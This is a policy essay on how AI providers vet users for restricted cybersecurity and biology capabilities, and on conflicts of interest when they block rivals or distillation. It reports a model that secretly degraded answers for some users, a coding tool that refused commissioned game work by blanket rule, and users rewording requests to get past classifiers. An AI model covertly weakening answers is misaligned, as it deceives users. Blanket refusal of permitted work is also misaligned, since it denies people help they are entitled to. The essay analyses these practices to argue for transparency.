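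Access to biology capabilities is harder for independent researchers to get because these programmes are for organisations. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities, and a colleague's approval doesn't extend to a researcher just because they have a university email address. Under OpenAI's biology terms, customers must also pay for third parties' losses if someone uses the customer's access in a way that breaks the rules. A drug company can insure against that more easily than a small charity can. Wybitul suggests manually approving researchers whose countries don't issue the usual certificates. This would also help independent scientists if the provider hired enough people to do it.

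Even people who qualify may not want to apply. An individual seeking Defense Access needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. The provider can then link a real name to questions about weaknesses in particular software. A biology programme can create a similar record of who asks about which pathogens. Those records help investigators, but they would also be useful to a spy or a thief. People may also avoid asking legitimate questions if they think someone is reading them. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that reveal as little as possible about individual users.

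Some organisations can't let an outside company store their data. In April, *Cyber Use Case*, an Anthropic application form, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented Anthropic from keeping their prompts. The programme now accepts some of them if they already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let customers keep the records in cloud storage they control.

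Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, can't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so only customers with an exemption from data storage can join through it. These are the customers whose work Anthropic can inspect least. An exemption may reflect careful checks on the customer, but it still removes a way to detect theft or misuse.

### What the companies report about applications

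In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications to its cybersecurity programme within seven business days. By early December, the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval.

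A two-week wait is tolerable for a planned test but too long for a company already under attack. Anthropic reduces the problem by giving applicants any lower level of access they qualify for while it considers the rest of their request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The companies' descriptions of these programmes include no totals for applications, approvals or rejections. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but those are separate from biology verification. Without verification figures, outsiders can't tell whether small laboratories or applicants from poorer countries fail more often. Each company should publish approval rates and waiting times by type of applicant and region.

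A provider should also test how often it wrongly approves applicants, by hiring people to apply with invented companies and borrowed credentials. Providers already pay testers to attack their classifiers, and a programme that depends on vetting should have its vetting tested too. The share of false applicants who get through would be a rough estimate of how often real attackers could.

### When verification is better than a general block

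Whether a provider should open a trusted access programme depends on how much value it restores and how much damage a wrongly admitted user could do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 honest organisations apply, the provider admits 80% of them, and each admitted organisation gains $10,000 a year. Vetting and monitoring cost $1 million a year. The programme is then worth $7 million a year before counting misuse.

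Suppose two attackers also apply each year and each has a 10% chance of getting in, so the provider admits one every five years on average. The programme does more good than harm if each admitted attacker causes less than $35 million of expected damage. If monitoring would prevent half the damage, the limit doubles to $70 million.

An attacker who uses the access to break into a company might do $5 million of damage, which is well below either limit. If admitting one attacker instead carried a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $1 billion. The programme's expected harm would then be nearly 29 times its benefit, even though it rejected 90% of attackers.

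Exploit-writing for professional testers is a good candidate for trusted access because fairly few people need it, many of them can prove what they do, and it is worth a lot to each of them. The provider can also often detect misuse and cut off the account before a break-in is finished. The most destructive actions should stay blocked for verified users too, since an honest tester rarely needs them.

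Verification is a poor solution for people asking about their blood tests. There are too many of them, each question is worth little, and nobody should have to show identification to ask one. The provider should improve the classifier instead, as Anthropic did in August.

Advanced virology meets the first two conditions very well, because the researchers are few, known to their institutions and doing valuable work. But a dangerous project can move from the model to a private laboratory, where the provider can't see it, and one success could be catastrophic. A provider can reasonably give verified laboratories help designing vaccines and analyzing viral data. It should keep refusing help with the few steps that would contribute most to a weapon, even to verified laboratories, unless it can closely supervise the specific project.

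If a programme is the only source of a capability, more attackers will apply, and they will put more effort into their applications. A provider that widens access should therefore start with a small group, measure what goes wrong, and expand only while it can still investigate the warnings it receives.

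## Who should decide when the provider itself gains from withholding?

Anthropic lets verified security testers and biologists apply for capabilities that it withholds from everyone else, but it lists no such programme for people who build advanced AI models, many of whom are its competitors. A provider loses some customers when it blocks exploit-writing, which gives it a reason not to block too much. It has less reason to keep a block on help with building rival models narrow, because it may profit from that block.

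### Fable 5's hidden restriction

When Fable 5 launched, frontier AI development was the only one of its four restricted areas where users saw no notice if a classifier flagged their request. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which states that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but the system would make the answer less useful. It could change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a small set of retrained weights.

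The restriction covered work such as building pretraining systems, training a model across many machines and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

An engineer at one of those organisations might have unknowingly built on a deliberately weakened answer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the next day Anthropic had decided to keep the restriction but make it visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

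Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release Fable sooner.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that logic but argues that secrecy does more damage than it prevents. By its figures, the hidden version would have altered about 300 requests in a million, and a visible version ten times as broad would affect 3,000. But if users worried about secret changes to 3% of their requests, they would doubt 30,000 answers in a million.

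Secrecy would also have concealed the restriction's mistakes. Anthropic expected very few false positives, but users who don't know about an error can't report it or switch to another tool, and they might waste an expensive training run on bad advice. The method was also hard to get right, and Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5.

The commentary points out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects without telling users. But that training mostly applies to all users alike, so outsiders can find the limits by testing. Fable's restriction depended on what the system inferred a person was building, and it presented a weakened answer as a normal one.

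### Slowing careless rivals or protecting a lead

Anthropic later put similar classifiers on Opus 5.5, so it evidently sees the restriction as more than a launch precaution. Its revised system card justifies the restriction by citing the risk of speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous AI without comparable safeguards, although Anthropic is unsure how severe that risk is. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports two more reasons the company gave Fortune. Its terms of service already prohibit customers from using Claude to build competing models, a rule it called standard across the industry. It also wants to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to get more out of their own AI chips.

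These reasons would justify different restrictions, and only the commercial one justifies blocking every competitor. A laboratory with strong safeguards should be able to get an exemption if the danger is careless development, and Anthropic has no need to block an American university if the danger is foreign chips.

The restriction applies to all Fable users, which fits the commercial reason best. One heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". But a security restriction might also have to be broad, because Anthropic can't always tell who its customers are. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* cites reports that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance got around a ban by using overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs. Anthropic's list for Fable 5.1 also includes low-level software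 for "certain non-standard chips", which fits the national-security reason well.

The safety argument for withholding is serious. If advanced AI is dangerous, a company that helps less careful developers build it faster adds to the danger, and a contract won't stop the developers most willing to break the terms of service. According to the commentary on the system card, a purely commercial motive is legitimate too, since a company doesn't have to sell its best tool to competitors, who can still use Opus.

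Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models, called the original policy "market entrenchment". He argued that AI is safer when researchers outside a few companies can study and build it, and that the policy restricts those researchers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications. The comparison is a good objection to the commercial reason for the policy, but it doesn't address the safety reason, because a rival word processor isn't dangerous.

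The evidence of uplift is mixed. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers. By August, Claude was making the company's AI research significantly faster, though Anthropic didn't think it had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even a 30% increase in speed would let a rival finish a year's work in just over nine months. But Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests, so the important figure is how much faster a rival would work with Fable than with Opus. Anthropic didn't give that figure in its explanation of the restriction.

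Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, thought Anthropic had the policy backwards. He proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

Howard's rule would probably narrow the gap between companies more than it slowed the field, because a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one. The frontier would then advance, and the new leader would have to abstain. Someone would also have to check that the leader was really abstaining.

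An argument Anthropic made in February also applies to Howard's proposal. The company had just dropped a pledge to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It said that if careful developers paused alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

Howard's proposal is still a useful test of motive. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic adds to the danger when it uses its own best model. Its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before release. A provider that blocks rivals for safety reasons should be willing to limit its own use of the same capability, or explain why its use is safer.

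On the published evidence, Anthropic has a reasonable case for refusing to help adversaries improve their chips, but a much weaker one for giving a less capable model to a university group that studies how to train large models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Restrictions on distillation raise the same conflict of interest. Training a model on a stronger model's answers may cost far less than discovering the same methods independently. The stronger model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for this training.

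Anthropic therefore never shows users the raw reasoning of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Developers get a summary or nothing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's classifiers also block attempts to extract the reasoning, but users can still ask why the model did something.

Security and commercial arguments for withholding can both apply to the same request. The security argument is that a copy of the model may acquire some of the original's dangerous skills but none of its classifiers or account monitoring. The commercial argument is that a company can't recover the cost of its research if competitors can cheaply copy the result.

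Lambert finds Anthropic's public claims about Chinese distillation too vague to be fully believable, and suspects that providers could stop more of the copying, but only by making their models less capable and losing business. If this guess is right, companies are already weighing security against revenue without explaining how. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objects that Anthropic trained its own models on the open internet and now treats people who train on its outputs as thieves. This is a fair complaint about the commercial rule, but it has little force against the security reason, because an unguarded copy is just as dangerous whatever the original was trained on.

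A provider can partly separate the two motives by looking at what and how much someone collects. A teacher who saves 100 answers to train a small spelling tutor costs the provider almost nothing and endangers nobody. Someone who collects a million worked solutions to hacking problems could train a capable hacking model with no safeguards. A security restriction should focus on the second kind of collection, but no list of dangerous subjects will catch everything, because general reasoning skill also transfers. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can already see its full reasoning, so hiding Claude's reasoning prevents only the harm that its better reasoning would add.

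Companies may protect their products through contracts, but they should say when a rule is commercial. Ball warned that the hidden policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. If people believe this, they may also dismiss a well-founded warning about bioweapons.

### Rules for a provider with something to gain

A provider with a conflict of interest should make its decision easy for others to check. It should start by publishing what it restricts and telling users whenever a restriction affects them. Anthropic now does both, though its published lists are still vague in places. For example, a chip designer can't tell which chips count as "non-standard".

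Users also need a way to challenge a mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how Opus 5.5 handles each restricted area.

| Area | What happens to a flagged request | Is there a verification programme? | Does Anthropic charge for a request it blocks before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes, for other Claude models | No |
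| Biology | Opus 5 answers | Yes, for organisations | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers | None listed | Yes |
| Distillation | Anthropic refuses it | None listed | Yes |

The two areas without a programme are the two in which Anthropic competes with the people it blocks. Those users can press "Send feedback", which may improve the classifier but doesn't guarantee them a decision. An appeal should go to a person who can lift the block for that user and must give a reason. For frontier AI development, Anthropic could let universities and safety researchers apply for access, and have an outside organisation judge the applications.

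Customers who aren't the provider's rivals also need a way to appeal. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes developers' complaints that Anthropic's coding tool was refusing commissioned work and offered no exemption. One called it "a blanket category rule against 'games'". A developer whose client owns the original game has a good answer to a copyright concern, but needs a way to present it to the provider.

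The provider should also publish its evidence for a restriction, a review date, and the results that would lead it to lift the restriction. For frontier AI development, Anthropic could give skilled engineers the same tasks with Fable and with Opus, and lift the block on any task where Fable helped little more than Opus. It could also lift the block when an open-weight model did the work equally well. Anthropic says it keeps making its classifiers more precise, but its help pages give no date for deciding whether to keep this restriction.

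Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company has missed or would prefer not to see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. METR had seen some non-public material and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). A similar review would be a good way to check a restriction on rivals, although the reviewer would need different material, such as a sample of blocked requests and the company's internal discussion of why it blocks them.

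Reviewers should also check that safeguards run where the company thinks they do. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, eleven months after it began.

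OpenAI's practice is harder to compare. Its *Safety overview* (2026), on GPT-6 Astra, lists no restriction on frontier AI development. Astra refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI flags as high risk, and the overview doesn't mention notifying those users or letting them contest the flag. They can see a refusal and look for help elsewhere, but they may not know that other customers would have got an answer. OpenAI also has outsiders test Astra for jailbreaks, which checks whether its safeguards work but not whether OpenAI has set them fairly.

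The evidence on Google is older. In late 2025, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had given only a brief overview of its safety tests for Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the results. That is weak evidence of how Google handles Gemini 4. Google is helping Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft draft a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which could make the companies' decisions easier to compare.

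### Could the government decide instead?

A government may seem a better judge because it doesn't compete with AI companies for customers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives federal agencies a role before release but lets companies decline (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and gathers foreign intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order specifies that this section doesn't authorise mandatory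 licensing or approval of new models.

The order could help a provider judge hacking risks, because the NSA knows things about attackers that a company doesn't. It doesn't address restrictions on rivals, since the test covers only cybersecurity. The test is also classified, so it gives the public no evidence. A company that helps choose the trusted partners could favour its own customers.

Anthropic responded to the order with commitments at the end of June. It promised to give designated officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for government tests and to report significant jailbreaks promptly. But the commitments are voluntary, and they cover dangers to the country more than unfairness to competitors.

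Officials' decisions can also be unpredictable. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, described the final order as scaled back. But Lennett (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026) called the two versions nearly identical, and Pompilio (*White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026) said the same of a leaked draft and the final order. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what the objection changed. Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although its new framework was supposed to be voluntary.

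Different parts of the government have also treated Anthropic differently. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to give the Pentagon full access to Claude, objecting to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and contractors. In June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations resume using Mythos, but in September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model, Semafor reported. The Pentagon may have had good security reasons, but a company in a dispute with one department could reasonably worry that another would use a safety review to punish it.

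The US government wants American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, so it isn't neutral about rivals either and has little reason to question a restriction that Anthropic defends on those grounds. It may also want the withheld capability for itself.

Governments are better placed to set the procedure than to make each decision. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish their safety tests, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months. A law could also require providers to notify users, give reasons and hear appeals, which are the duties that matter most when a provider blocks its competitors. Anthropic wants rules of this kind to apply equally to all frontier developers, which would stop one company from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

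A competition authority could then examine restrictions on rivals while a security agency examined the claims of danger. If the security agency found no meaningful uplift, the provider would have to defend the block as a commercial rule.
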